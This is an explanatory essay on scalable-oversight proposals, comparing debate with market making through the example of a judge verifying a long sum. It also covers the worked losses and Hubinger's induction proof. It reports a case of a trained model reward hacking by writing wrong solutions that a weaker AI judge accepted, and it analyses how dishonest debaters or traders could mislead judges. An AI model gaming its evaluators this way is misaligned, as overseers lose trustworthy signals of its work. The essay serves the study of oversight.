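# Market making and debate: can a judge who checks only small steps verify a large sum?

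## The problem: adding a long list when the judge can add only two numbers

Debate and market making are two proposals from scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In debate, two AI models argue for rival answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. In market making, which the researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, one model predicts a human judge's final answer, and a second model earns reward for arguments that move the prediction. Both methods aim to train a model on questions that the judge could not answer alone.

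In the discussion that followed Hubinger's proposal, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised an objection using the example of a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and is asked for the sum of a long list. Shah argued that debate could lead this judge to the right total in a short exchange, while market making would need an exchange about as long as the list.

### Judging answers that one cannot check

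Developers train language models partly on human judgement. People rate a model's outputs, or a second model imitates their ratings, and training makes highly rated outputs more frequent. This works as long as the ratings reflect quality. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which introduced debate, arranged tasks by how much a person can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise a good result. On still harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so a high rating shows only that the answer looked right.

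*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, illustrates the problem with a physicist hired to answer physics questions. If the physicist is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson, he or she has a reason to be lazy and wrong. *Writeup* also describes a case from actual training, in which human raters watched flat video clips of a model acting in a three-dimensional simulator, and the model learned behaviour that looked right only in the clips.

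More recent measurements used an AI judge instead of a human. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and had a smaller, weaker model score its solutions. The experimenters knew the correct answers but kept them out of the training. As training went on, the judge's scores kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The experimenters could see the decline because they had an answer key, but on a task without one, the rising scores would have looked like progress.

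*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the problem of training a model to give right answers that people cannot compute from the problem of checking that a trained model gives them. It notes that theoretical work on debate has dealt mostly with checking. Adding the long list is also mainly a checking problem, so solving it would not show whether training would produce models that argue in the way described below.

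### Why a sum makes a clean test

A list of numbers has one undisputed total, and the judge can do every step of the addition, so the only difficulty is the list's length. Real questions are hard in other ways. Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people on tricky physics problems and found that dishonest debaters benefited from vague wording and from concepts the judge had never met. A list of numbers contains neither, so if a method of oversight fails on it, the method's design is at fault.

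Spot checks also can't verify a sum, because a change in one entry changes the total. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose a debater says that two thirds of the papers support the claim, when most actually do not. Then at least a quarter of the papers the debater counts in favour do not support it, and a few random checks will probably find one. If the debater says instead that 50 of the 99 support it, a single error changes the result, as it does in a sum, so the checker has to go through all 50.

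Suppose the list is 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, which adds up to 31. A judge working alone keeps a running total: 3 + 1 = 4, 4 + 4 = 8, 8 + 1 = 9, and then 14, 23, 25 and 31. That takes seven additions. A list of N numbers takes N − 1 additions, so a list of a million numbers would take 999,999.

A single model that knows the total is little help to the judge. Suppose the model gives a total of 33. To prove it, the model would have to write out the whole running sum, and the judge would have to read every line, which saves no work. The model could instead give two subtotals, 9 for the first four numbers and 24 for the last four. The judge can confirm that 9 + 24 = 33, but cannot confirm the 9 or the 24 without adding up the entries.

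### Debate by halving

Debate gives the adviser an opponent. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, both models see the question and each chooses its own answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the transcript and decides who wins, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues describe a way to debate long calculations by repeatedly splitting them in half. Their example is counting the prime numbers below a very large number. One debater states the count for the whole range and for each half. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false, and the opponent points to it. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality.

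The same method works on the list of eight. If the honest debater answers 31 and the dishonest debater answers 33, the dishonest debater must justify 33 by splitting it.

| Split | Claim in dispute | Halves that the dishonest debater offers | True values | Half that the honest debater disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight numbers make 33 | 9 (for 3, 1, 4, 1) and 24 (for 5, 9, 2, 6) | 9 and 22 | 24 |
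| 2 | 5, 9, 2, 6 make 24 | 14 (for 5, 9) and 10 (for 2, 6) | 14 and 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 2, 6 make 10 | 4 and 6 | 2 and 6 | 4 |

After the third split, the dispute is about one entry. The judge checks the seventh number in the list, finds 2 where the dishonest debater claimed 4, and declares the honest debater the winner.

The judge has checked three additions (9 + 24, 14 + 10 and 4 + 6, all correct) and looked up one number. The dishonest debater lost because the sums given for the two halves must add up to the claimed total at each split. Splitting 33 into the true sums, 9 and 22, would have lost immediately, since the judge can see that they make 31. The dishonest debater can put the surplus of 2 in the left half or the right half, or put 1 in each, but cannot get rid of it. Every split confines the dispute to a shorter stretch of the list, and once that stretch is a single entry, the judge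 can look it up and see that the claimed number is false.

Each split halves the disputed stretch, so a list of N numbers needs about log₂ N splits. That is three splits for eight numbers, about ten for a thousand and about twenty for a million.

The rules must also protect a true answer from a false objection. Suppose the honest debater defends 31 and the dishonest debater disputes it. The honest debater splits 31 into 9 and 22, and the dishonest debater must reject one of them. If the dishonest debater rejects 22, the honest debater splits it into 14 and 8. If the dishonest debater then rejects 8, the honest debater splits it into 2 and 6. The judge looks up whichever entry the dishonest debater finally disputes and finds that the honest debater stated it correctly.

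*Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) applies the same trick outside AI, to two parties who hold conflicting versions of a blockchain's records. Each party arranges its version as a tree. At each step, the verifier asks both parties for the two branches below its current position and follows the first branch on which they differ, until it reaches the first record in dispute.

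Even a cleverer debate could not make do with far less than log N if the answer depends on every part of the input. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must inspect, in the transcript and the input together, to decide a yes-or-no question correctly. If the judge inspects k bits, choosing each based on the values of the ones before, there are at most 2ᵏ different bits the judge could reach across all possible debates. When the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all n of them, so k is at least log n.

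Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe another layout, cross-examination, where one debater writes out every intermediate result at once and the other names one faulty step. On the list of eight, the dishonest debater would write seven sums: 4, 5, 14 and 10 for the pairs, 9 and 24 for the two halves, and 33 for the whole. The honest debater would name the line 2 + 6 = 10. The judge reads only that line, although the full text is as long as the calculation.

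### What the opponent contributes

At every split the judge accepts one half without checking it: the 9 at the first, the 14 at the second, and the 6 at the third. All three are true, and the judge accepts them because the honest debater, who knows the numbers and wants to win, would have disputed them had they been false. Irving and colleagues picture all the arguments on a question as a tree and a debate as one path through it. Because strong adversaries chose the path, it is evidence about the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an expert's move is good but can count the score after two experts finish a game.

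The judge only has to find which of two rivals is wrong, and it can do that by checking one fact on which they differ, so it never works out the total. *Refereed Learning* (2025) contains a simple version of this idea, in which a verifier lets two rivals answer its queries. When they first disagree, the verifier makes a single query of its own, and from then on it relies on the rival who told the truth.

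This method assumes that the honest debater can tell which half of the list has the wrong total. If the honest debater knew only that 33 was wrong and chose halves by chance, and the dishonest debater kept the whole error in one place, the honest debater would reach the false entry one time in eight, or one time in N for a list of N entries. That is no better than opening an entry at random. According to Li and colleagues, a major obstacle for the theory of debate is that, on some questions, a dishonest debater can produce an argument whose flaw an equally powerful opponent cannot find. Sums avoid this problem because a model that can add the whole list can add half of it. For questions in general, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that experiments must determine whether it holds in any given setting.

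Debates in ordinary language are much less tidy than the one about the list. In the early free-form debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer the exchange away from the weak parts of the argument. The researchers responded with rules much like halving, where each new round is about one disputed claim from the previous round.

An opponent does seem to help human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Still, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and these judges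 were much less reliable than the judge in the example, who adds without error.

Kenton and colleagues also saw a benefit in training. When they added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. But they had to limit the critic to 150 words, because the judge favoured long critiques and the critic won almost every time without a limit.

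### From an opponent to a price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event occurs and nothing if it does not. On the evening of 5 November 2024, contracts on the US presidential election traded near 62 cents, and journalists often read such a price directly as a probability, here 62%. The rationale is that a trader with good grounds to think the event is more likely than the price implies expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. When nobody has information that would justify another trade, the price reflects what the traders know.

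Real markets only roughly match this ideal. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) examined 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices on political events are too close to 50 cents. Le estimates that a political contract trading at 70 cents on Kalshi a week before the outcome has about an 83% chance of paying out.

Market making uses this mechanism for oversight. The event to forecast is the judge's own final answer, and the news that moves the price is an argument that the judge may read. A price that no argument can move would represent the judge's settled view, which should be 31 for the list of eight numbers. But nobody in this market has the honest debater's job of disputing whichever half is false, and a judge who can add only two numbers has no obvious reason to believe that the halves come to 9 and 22. Can a market of predictions still bring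 that judge to the right total with a transcript as short as a debate's?

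## How market making trains a model to predict the judge

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) trains a predictor and a trader side by side on the same questions. The predictor forecasts the judge's final answer, and the trader writes the arguments. Training needs no answer key, because the predictor is trained to match the judge's final answer and the trader is rewarded for moving the predictor's estimates.

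### The loop for a yes-or-no question

The simplest version handles only yes-or-no questions. Each question goes through four steps, starting at t = 0 with an empty transcript.

1. The predictor reads the question and the transcript so far, and gives a probability pₜ that the judge will finally answer yes.
2. The trader reads the same material and adds an argument, chosen to move the predictor's next estimate as far as possible from pₜ.
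3. Steps 1 and 2 repeat, with t rising by one each time, until the predictions stop changing or a set number of rounds has passed.
4. The judge reads the whole transcript and gives p*, a final estimate of the probability that the answer is yes.

Hubinger does not say how steady the predictions must be before the loop stops. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran a similar loop with language models in *From Competition to Coordination* (2025). They stopped once the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other or the predictor had made ten predictions.

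Training adjusts each model so as to reduce a number called its loss. For the prediction at step t, the predictor's loss is the cross-entropy

−p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ),

which is smallest when pₜ equals p* and becomes very large when the predictor is confident of the wrong answer. The same p* scores every prediction in the run, including the one the predictor made before it had read any argument. The predictor therefore does best by forecasting where the judge will end up, even if the judge would give a different answer at that moment.

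The trader's loss for its argument at step t is

−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

An argument that moves the prediction by 0.3 in either direction has a loss of −0.3. This formula includes neither the truth nor p*, so it doesn't directly reward the trader for being right. After the last argument there is no next prediction to compare with, but running the predictor once more can supply one. Hubinger also requires both models to be myopic, meaning each chooses its output only to reduce its loss at the current step.

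### Three rounds on one question

Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime, and the judge can multiply but would not get far searching for divisors without help. The predictor's first estimate is 0.40.

| Round | Prediction before | Trader's argument | Prediction after | Trader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | None of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 divides 8,051 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 83 × 97 = 8,051 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
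| 3 | 0.05 | The product checks out another way: 90² − 7² = 8,100 − 49 = 8,051 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

The judge reads all three arguments, does the multiplication and answers p* = 0.02. Measured against that answer, the four predictions have losses of 0.519 for the opening 0.40, 1.187 for 0.70, 0.110 for 0.05 and 0.098 for 0.02. Even the last prediction, which matches p* exactly, has a loss above zero, because the judge is still 2% unsure.

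The argument in round 1 is true but misleading, and the trader earned 0.30 with it. Training on many such questions moves the early predictions towards the final answer. A predictor that has learned to spot factors will start near 0.02 and stay there after the remark about small divisors, because it is trained to predict the judge's view after the judge has seen the factors. The trader then has no argument that moves the prediction, so it earns nothing.

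Training ends at that point, and Hubinger deploys the predictor, which can answer new questions immediately, without a transcript or a judge. The trader is of little use because its objective keeps shifting. Whenever it finds an argument that works, the predictor learns to account for it.

It matters that the target is the judge's final answer. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) works through an example in which an event has a probability of 0.1. One piece of information raises this to 0.4, but a reader who also has a second piece puts it at 0.2. An informant who knows both pieces and is paid for their immediate effect will show only the first, because it raises the probability by 0.3 alone, while the two together raise it by only 0.1.

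The loop weakens this incentive in two ways. First, the next argument can supply the missing piece, which earns a reward of 0.2 for moving the prediction from 0.4 to 0.2. Second, once the predictor has learned that the correction usually follows, the first piece alone will move its prediction only to about 0.2. Both effects require the correction to appear in the transcript before the judge answers.

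### Questions with more than two answers

A yes-or-no predictor doesn't suit the list of eight numbers, because the judge wants a total. For open questions, Hubinger has the predictor assign a probability to every answer the judge might write, which a language model can do word by word. The predictor's loss is then −ln Pₜ(y*), where y* is the judge's final answer and Pₜ(y*) is the probability the predictor gave it at step t.

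The trader's loss becomes

−D_KL(Pₜ₊₁ ‖ Pₜ) = −Σ Pₜ₊₁(y) ln[Pₜ₊₁(y) / Pₜ(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The quantity D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the old set of probabilities does as a forecast of the new one. It is zero when nothing has changed.

Suppose the predictor gives 25% to a total of 31 and 75% to a total of 33, and an argument changes these to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.75), or about 0.95, so the trader's loss is −0.95. If the judge then answers 31, the predictor's loss is 1.39 for the earlier prediction and 0.11 for the later one.

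Hubinger sees an advantage here over debate, where the judge hears the best case for only two answers. The trader in market making can argue for any answer at any step, so the loop can settle only if a good case for 32 would also leave the prediction unchanged.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh generalise market making further, to any decision, and change what earns the reward. Copies of one model add pieces of information in turn, and after each piece the evaluator records what the best decision would now be. Once it has seen every piece, the evaluator estimates how much each one improved the decision and subtracts that piece's cost. Under this rule, the remark about small divisors would earn a negative reward if it had led the judge to call 8,051 prime, whereas Hubinger's trader would still receive 0.30 for it.

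### The market analogy

The idea came from a thought experiment about a prediction market in which a trader can influence the event. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs p dollars, and one that pays $1 if it does not costs 1 − p dollars. The trader's budget B is too small to shift the price, but the trader can take an action a that changes the event's probability from p to p_a.

A trader who is about to raise the probability should first buy "yes" contracts. The budget buys B/p of them, and after the action each is worth p_a on average, for an expected return of B·p_a/p. A trader who is about to lower the probability should buy "no" contracts instead, for an expected return of B(1 − p_a)/(1 − p). Choosing the better of the two gives

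B · max(p_a/p, (1 − p_a)/(1 − p)).

In market making, the actions are arguments, and the predictor acts as the market maker, who posts the price p. Hubinger notes that the return formula is much like distance, but with a different slope on each side of p. The difference can be large. At a price of 0.8, "yes" contracts cost 80 cents and "no" contracts cost 20, so a small fall in the probability can earn a higher return than a larger rise.

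| Move from a price of 0.8 | Expected return on $1 | Distance moved | D_KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 0.7 | $1.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Up to 1.0 | $1.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The analogy is loose because a trader in the imagined market would choose the argument that lowers the price to 0.7, while the distance loss favours the one that raises it to 1.0. The divergence also favours the move to 1.0, but it does correspond to a market quantity. If a bettor splits the budget between "yes" and "no" in the proportions p_a and 1 − p_a, the expected logarithm of the return per dollar is exactly D_KL.

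These differences affect which argument the trader offers first, but not where the loop can settle. If no argument moves the price, the trader gains nothing by any of the three measures.

### What a settled prediction means

Traders in the market can influence the event they are betting on, and any trader who could change its probability could profit by doing so. If the price is steady at 0.02, it should therefore already account for every such action, including those nobody has taken. By the same reasoning, Hubinger takes a settled prediction to be what the judge would think after hearing every available argument. This is close to what philosophers call a reflective equilibrium, a view that further reflection would not change.

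Such a view can be false. Hubinger acknowledges that in market making, as in debate, the judge may find some false argument more convincing than any true one. One reader of the proposal asked what the predictor would do with a question like "Is liberal democracy a good idea?", put to an educated person in 1690. People have argued about it ever since without settling it. If training stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the target on such a question would be whatever the judge happened to think at that point.

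The word "available" also matters, because useful information may cost too much to supply. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a case in which a first piece of information correctly favours option 1, a cheap second piece seems to refute it, and a third piece would refute the second but costs 100. Nobody supplies the third, since it costs more than it could earn, and so nobody supplies the first either. The evaluator stays with option 0, although someone with all the information would choose option 1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that the loss from such failures might be limited by the cost of defending the right answer, but they have not proved this.

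Even when arguments carry no penalty, a steady prediction shows only that no single argument would change it. Some proofs take several lines, none of which would change the judge's mind alone. A judge who reads "3 + 1 = 4" at the start of a long addition learns almost nothing about the total, so a trader that looks only at the current step may have little reason to write that line.

### Buying truth from a liar

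Market making closely resembles an earlier scheme in which a human informant plays the trader's role. In *how to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace considers an employer with a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow a plan, and an expert who has plenty of evidence but can't be trusted. The employer can verify that each piece of evidence is real, but the expert chooses which pieces to show, and so can probably make a case for either answer. The employer can't pay extra for the true answer either, because that would require already knowing which answer is true.

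Grace's solution is to pay the expert each time the employer changes their mind within a set period. Suppose the full evidence supports "yes". An expert who wants the money will not stop while the employer believes "no", because showing the rest of the evidence would change the employer's mind again and earn another payment. The expert may still withhold evidence that would not reverse the conclusion. Grace thinks the scheme works even if the employer does not always follow the evidence, as long as there is some chance that seeing all of it would change their mind.

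The expert also has to trust the employer, who could read the evidence, privately accept it and deny having changed their mind. To prevent this, Grace suggests that the employer commit to acting on their stated belief if the period ends with no further evidence, or commit to a bet on it. The employer would then lose by pretending to believe the wrong answer. Market making needs such a commitment less, because the trader's reward depends on the predictor's estimates, and training penalises the predictor for keeping an old estimate when the judge's final answer differs.

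Hubinger noticed the resemblance while working on the proposal, and reports that Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, had considered Grace's scheme and eventually judged it untenable. An expert who plans ahead can split the information into ever smaller pieces to collect more payments. Hubinger responds by requiring the trader to be myopic. A myopic trader should present, all at once, everything that pushes the prediction its way.

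### Cross-examining the trader

Grace's employer can verify every piece of evidence, but the trader in market making writes free text, some of which may be invented. As a defence, Hubinger borrows cross-examination from a version of debate. Each argument comes with a saved copy of the trader as it was when it wrote the argument. On the next turn, the trader can question that copy and look for contradictions in its answers. It can also use transparency tools, which read what a network computes internally, to look for signs that the copy internally represented its argument as false.

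Suppose the trader's first argument had been a false claim that a computer had tried every possible divisor of 8,051 and found none, and that the prediction had risen from 0.40 to 0.90. On the next turn, the trader questions the saved copy and shows that there was no such test. If the prediction falls back to 0.40, the trader earns 0.50 for exposing its own lie. Over time, the predictor should learn that such lies are exposed before the judge answers. They will then stop moving the prediction, and the trader will have no reason to tell them.

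This deters only the lies that a later argument can expose. Hubinger hopes that later arguments can expose every lie, but gives no proof, and much depends on how good the transparency tools are.

Cross-examination also does nothing to keep the predictor honest, although the predictor is the model that people will use. A stated prediction may affect what happens next, so in principle a predictor could lower its loss by steering the exchange towards an answer that is easy to forecast. Hubinger therefore has the judge check, with the predictor's help, that each model is myopic, and adds a term based on this check to both models' losses.

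### Shah's objection: the judge cannot trust a half-sum

The question about 8,051 suits market making well because the number's factors are hard to find but fit on one line, and the judge can check them with a single multiplication. Shah objects that Hubinger's proposal works only as far as the trader can give the judge a complete proof that is short enough to read. Debate can go further because its judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while a judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone.

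In Shah's example of the long sum, each argument may mention two numbers and state their sum. For the list of eight, the trader could write that the halves come to 9 and 22, which makes 31, or that they come to 9 and 24, which makes 33. Both additions are correct, but the judge can't tell whether the second half comes to 22 or 24.

In debate, the judge has reason to believe a claimed half-sum if the opponent doesn't dispute it, but market making has no opponent. The trader gets the same reward for moving the prediction from 31 to 33 as for moving it back, so its claim about a half-sum is not evidence that the half-sum is right.

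The remaining option is a running total, with every addition written out for the judge to check. In this plain version of market making, where arguments may not cite the predictor's answers to other questions, a list of N numbers takes N − 1 lines, compared with about log₂ N splits in debate. With twenty steps, the judge could verify the sum of 21 numbers by market making, or of about a million by debate.

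A deployed predictor answers without a transcript, but the length of the transcripts used in training still affects what it learns, because the judge's final answer is the training target. If the transcript stops after the first 20 additions on a list of a million numbers, the judge has to guess the total, and the predictor learns to forecast that guess. The predictor might well be able to compute the true total, but reporting it would give a higher loss.

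Shah concluded that market making is at a disadvantage to debate whatever the transcript length. If both methods use transcripts of the same length, market making can handle fewer questions. If market making uses much longer transcripts, it can handle as many questions as debate, but training takes more work because the judge has to read all of them.

Cross-examination might narrow this gap. If one argument puts the second half at 24, the trader could then ask the saved copy to split 24 into smaller sums, and to keep splitting until it gives a single entry that the judge can look up. This would be debate by halving, with the saved copy as the opponent, and it would work only if the copy gave definite answers. Hubinger called Shah's objection a very good point but answered it differently, by allowing the trader to quote the predictor's own answers for the two halves.

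## The induction proof: letting arguments quote the market's own predictions

In the discussion below *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger backed the reply to Shah with a proof. The proof assumes that both models can read the whole list. It calls the predictor an unexploitable market if no available argument can change its predictions on any question in the set. If arguments may quote the predictor's answers to other questions, the judge can adopt a strategy under which an unexploitable market gives the right total immediately, however long the list is.

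### The two arguments that the judge accepts

The judge settles on two forms of argument in advance and ignores everything else the trader writes.

1. A list with one number sums to that number.
2. A longer list sums to z, because the predictor gives x for the first half and y for the second half, and x + y = z.

If the list has an odd number of entries, the first half is shorter, so a list of three splits into one number followed by two.

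For the list 5, 9, 2, 6, the trader could write that the predictor gives 14 for 5, 9 and 8 for 2, 6, and that 14 + 8 = 22. The judge can check this by asking the predictor the two smaller questions, seeing whether it answers 14 and 8, and then doing one addition. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a longer treatment that Hubinger published in July 2020, explicitly assumes that the judge can query the models during training, as this check requires.

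Because of these checks, the trader can't misquote the predictor, add incorrectly or cut the list at a convenient place. Each list has exactly one acceptable argument, so the trader can only decide whether to present it.

The numbers x and y are the predictor's most probable answers, so moderate doubt about one half of the list doesn't distort the total. Suppose the predictor gives 60% to 8 and 40% to 10 for the list 2, 6. The quoted prediction is 8, and the total for 5, 9, 2, 6 is 22, which is correct. Quoting the average instead would give a half-sum of 8.8 and a total of 22.8, which is wrong.

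### Why a quoted half-sum is better evidence than a claimed one

In the new version, the half-sum comes from the predictor instead of the trader, and the trader has had a chance to dispute it on a separate question.

Suppose the predictor wrongly gives 10 as the sum of the list 2, 6. A trader working on 5, 9, 2, 6 may profit from this mistake by quoting the 10. But when training turns to the list 2, 6, the trader earns a reward for correcting the mistake. In the halving debate, an opponent disputes the false half during the same exchange. Here the correction happens on a different question, perhaps much earlier in training, and the judge relies on it having already happened.

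In Hubinger's first version of the training loop, the trader received only the predictor's answer to the current question. An argument of the second form also has to include the predictor's answers to other questions. A trader that can add will compute 2 + 6 = 8, but if the predictor currently answers 10, the judge will reject an argument that gives 8 as the predictor's answer. Hubinger therefore changed the proposal so that the trader can query the predictor on any question before writing its argument.

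The experiments by Gho and colleagues used single yes-or-no questions and no quoted predictions, so they do not test this version.

### The proof

The proof uses strong induction, a way of proving a statement for lists of every length. The first step is to prove the statement for lists of length 1, and the second is to show that if it holds for all lists shorter than n, it also holds for lists of length n. Ordinary induction would assume the statement only for lists of length n − 1, which doesn't help here because the halves of an eight-number list have four numbers each.

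The statement to prove is that an unexploitable predictor gives the true sum of every list, before it has read any argument.

If a list's only entry is a, an unexploitable predictor must answer a from the start. Suppose it gives some other answer. The trader then presents the first form of argument, that the list sums to a. The judge looks up the entry, sees that this is correct, and will answer a. A predictor that forecasts the judge accurately now moves to a. Since an argument has moved the prediction, the market was exploitable, which contradicts the assumption.

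Take a list of n numbers, where n is greater than one, and suppose the predictor is right on every shorter list. Each half of the list is shorter than the whole and contains at least one number, so the quoted predictions x and y are the true sums of the halves. The judge accepts only one argument, which adds x and y to get z, the true sum of the whole list. If the predictor gave any other total, the trader could present this argument, the judge would answer z, and the prediction would move. An unexploitable predictor therefore already gives z.

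Conversely, if the predictor gives the true sum on every list, the only acceptable argument on each question confirms its prediction, so the trader has nothing to exploit. Such a predictor is possible, since an ordinary program that adds the numbers would be one. The proof shows that any other set of answers can be exploited.

Both steps require the predictor to change its estimate after reading a good argument. A predictor whose output didn't depend on the transcript would meet the definition of an unexploitable market, since no argument could move it, but it could still be wrong on every list. The predictor's loss rules this out by penalising it for staying at 10 when the judge answers 8. Hubinger's loop also allows the trader's last argument to be scored against the judge's actual answer instead of the predictor's next estimate, in which case the trader would still earn a reward if the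 predictor didn't move. The proof therefore needs a predictor that forecasts the judge's response correctly and that the trader cannot move.

Hubinger does not specify what the judge should answer if the trader presents no acceptable argument. The judge would have to guess, and the predictor would learn to forecast that guess, as with a transcript that stops too early. One fix would be to require an argument of an accepted form on every question and to discard any run without one.

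According to *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, training needs the trader even though it earns nothing at the endpoint, because the arguments it could make rule out every other set of answers. If the predictor drifted from 31 to 32, the trader would immediately have a profitable argument to make.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also use induction to find the equilibrium of their generalised version, but they work backwards through the moves on a single question instead of upwards from smaller questions.

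### Fifteen questions for eight numbers

For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, the proof works through these questions:

| Lists | Number of questions | What the judge checks | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | 8 | One entry each | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 |
| Pairs | 4 | 3 + 1, 4 + 1, 5 + 9, 2 + 6 | 4, 5, 14, 8 |
| Fours | 2 | 4 + 5, 14 + 8 | 9, 22 |
| Whole list | 1 | 9 + 22 | 31 |

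That makes 15 questions, with one small check for each: eight entries to look up and seven additions. (The two 1s count as separate questions because they stand at different places in the list.)

For N numbers there are 2N − 1 questions. N of them are about single numbers. Each of the others joins two neighbouring stretches of the list, and it takes N − 1 joins to turn N separate numbers into a single list, wherever the cuts fall.

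The proof also works if the list is cut somewhere other than the middle. One reader of Hubinger's proposal suggested an argument that splits off only the last number: the predictor gives 143 for everything before it, the last number is 12, and 143 + 12 = 155. The same induction applies because the list without its last number is shorter than the original. This method uses as many questions as halving, but they form a much longer chain. With eight numbers, a wrong sum for the first two would feed into six larger totals, compared with two under halving. With a million numbers, it would feed into 999,998 totals, compared with about 19.

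### Planting an error

Suppose the predictor gives 10 instead of 8 for the list 2, 6, and its other answers are consistent with the predictions quoted for them. It then gives 14 + 10 = 24 for 5, 9, 2, 6 and 9 + 24 = 33 for the whole list, so three of its 15 answers are wrong.

The trader can do nothing about this on the whole list, because the only argument the judge accepts there quotes 9 and 24 and arrives at 33, which the predictor already gives. The same is true of 5, 9, 2, 6, where the argument quotes 14 and 10 and arrives at the predictor's 24. The accepted argument gives a different answer from the predictor only on the list 2, 6, where it quotes the predictor's values for the single numbers, 2 and 6, and arrives at 8 instead of 10.

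Once training has corrected that answer, the next total up becomes exploitable, and then the one above it.

| State of training | Answer for 2, 6 | Answer for 5, 9, 2, 6 | Answer for the whole list | Where the trader can exploit an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error planted | 10 | 24 | 33 | 2, 6 |
| After one correction | 8 | 24 | 33 | 5, 9, 2, 6 |
| After two corrections | 8 | 22 | 33 | The whole list |
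| After three corrections | 8 | 22 | 31 | Nowhere |

The dishonest debater gave the same false answers, 33, 24 and 10, in the halving debate, but in market making nobody traces the error to its source. If training asked only for the sum of the whole list, the predictor would stay at 33 indefinitely, and training would appear to have succeeded because the prediction was stable.

Until the correction arrives, training also penalises correct predictions. Suppose the predictor still gives 24 for 5, 9, 2, 6 but, for the whole list, puts 90% on the correct total, 31, and 10% on 33. The trader quotes the 9 and the 24, the judge adds them and answers 33, and the predictor's loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If the percentages were reversed, the loss would be only 0.11, so training pushes the predictor from the right total to the wrong one.

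In reply to the proof, Shah pointed out that the judge has to trust outputs it cannot verify. Shah thought this might break the training process, because the trader can point to a wrong output and the judge will give feedback as if it were right. Shah accepted that the sum avoids the worst of this problem, because each claim rests on smaller claims until the judge can check one directly. Shah expected that in practice training would build up the answers from the smallest questions.

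This approach is modelled on iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) introduced in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* as a way to train on problems too complicated for a person to judge directly. The method combines solutions to easier subproblems into a training signal for harder ones, without an external reward function. The paper reported that it learned complex behaviour efficiently on algorithmic tasks, where "easier" has a clear meaning.

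The order of the questions can greatly affect how many passes training needs. Suppose, as an idealisation, that every answer starts out wrong and that one visit to a question is enough to bring the predictor's answer into line with the accepted argument. One pass through the 15 questions, from single numbers up to the whole list, then corrects every answer. In the opposite order, the first pass secures only the answers for single numbers, the second secures those for pairs, and the answer for the whole list is not secure until the fourth. For a million numbers, the opposite order would take 21 passes.

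Hubinger suggested a looser arrangement, in which training switches to a sub-question some percentage of the time, possibly when doing so would help most. Another reader expected correct answers to "creep up" from small cases to large ones, as long as the judge knows that a partly trained predictor is more reliable on small cases and the judge gives more weight to arguments that build on them.

### Three separate costs

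Hubinger described the result as convincing the judge in O(1) time, meaning the time does not grow with the length of the list. This is true of the transcript for each question, but not of training as a whole.

| Length of list | Splits in a debate | Lines in plain market making | Arguments per question with quoted predictions | Questions to settle for that list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
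| 1,000 | About 10 | 999 | 1 | 1,999 |
| 1,000,000 | About 20 | 999,999 | 1 | 1,999,999 |

The transcript for each question needs only one argument, which the judge checks with two queries and one addition. Judged by transcript length, market making therefore does better than debate, the reverse of Shah's comparison. The number of steps is constant, but the text still grows slightly with the list. For long lists, the argument must name the halves by position, as in "entries 500,001 to 1,000,000", because a judge who had to read all the numbers in each half would be reading the entire list. The number of digits in these positions and in the totals grows roughly as log N.

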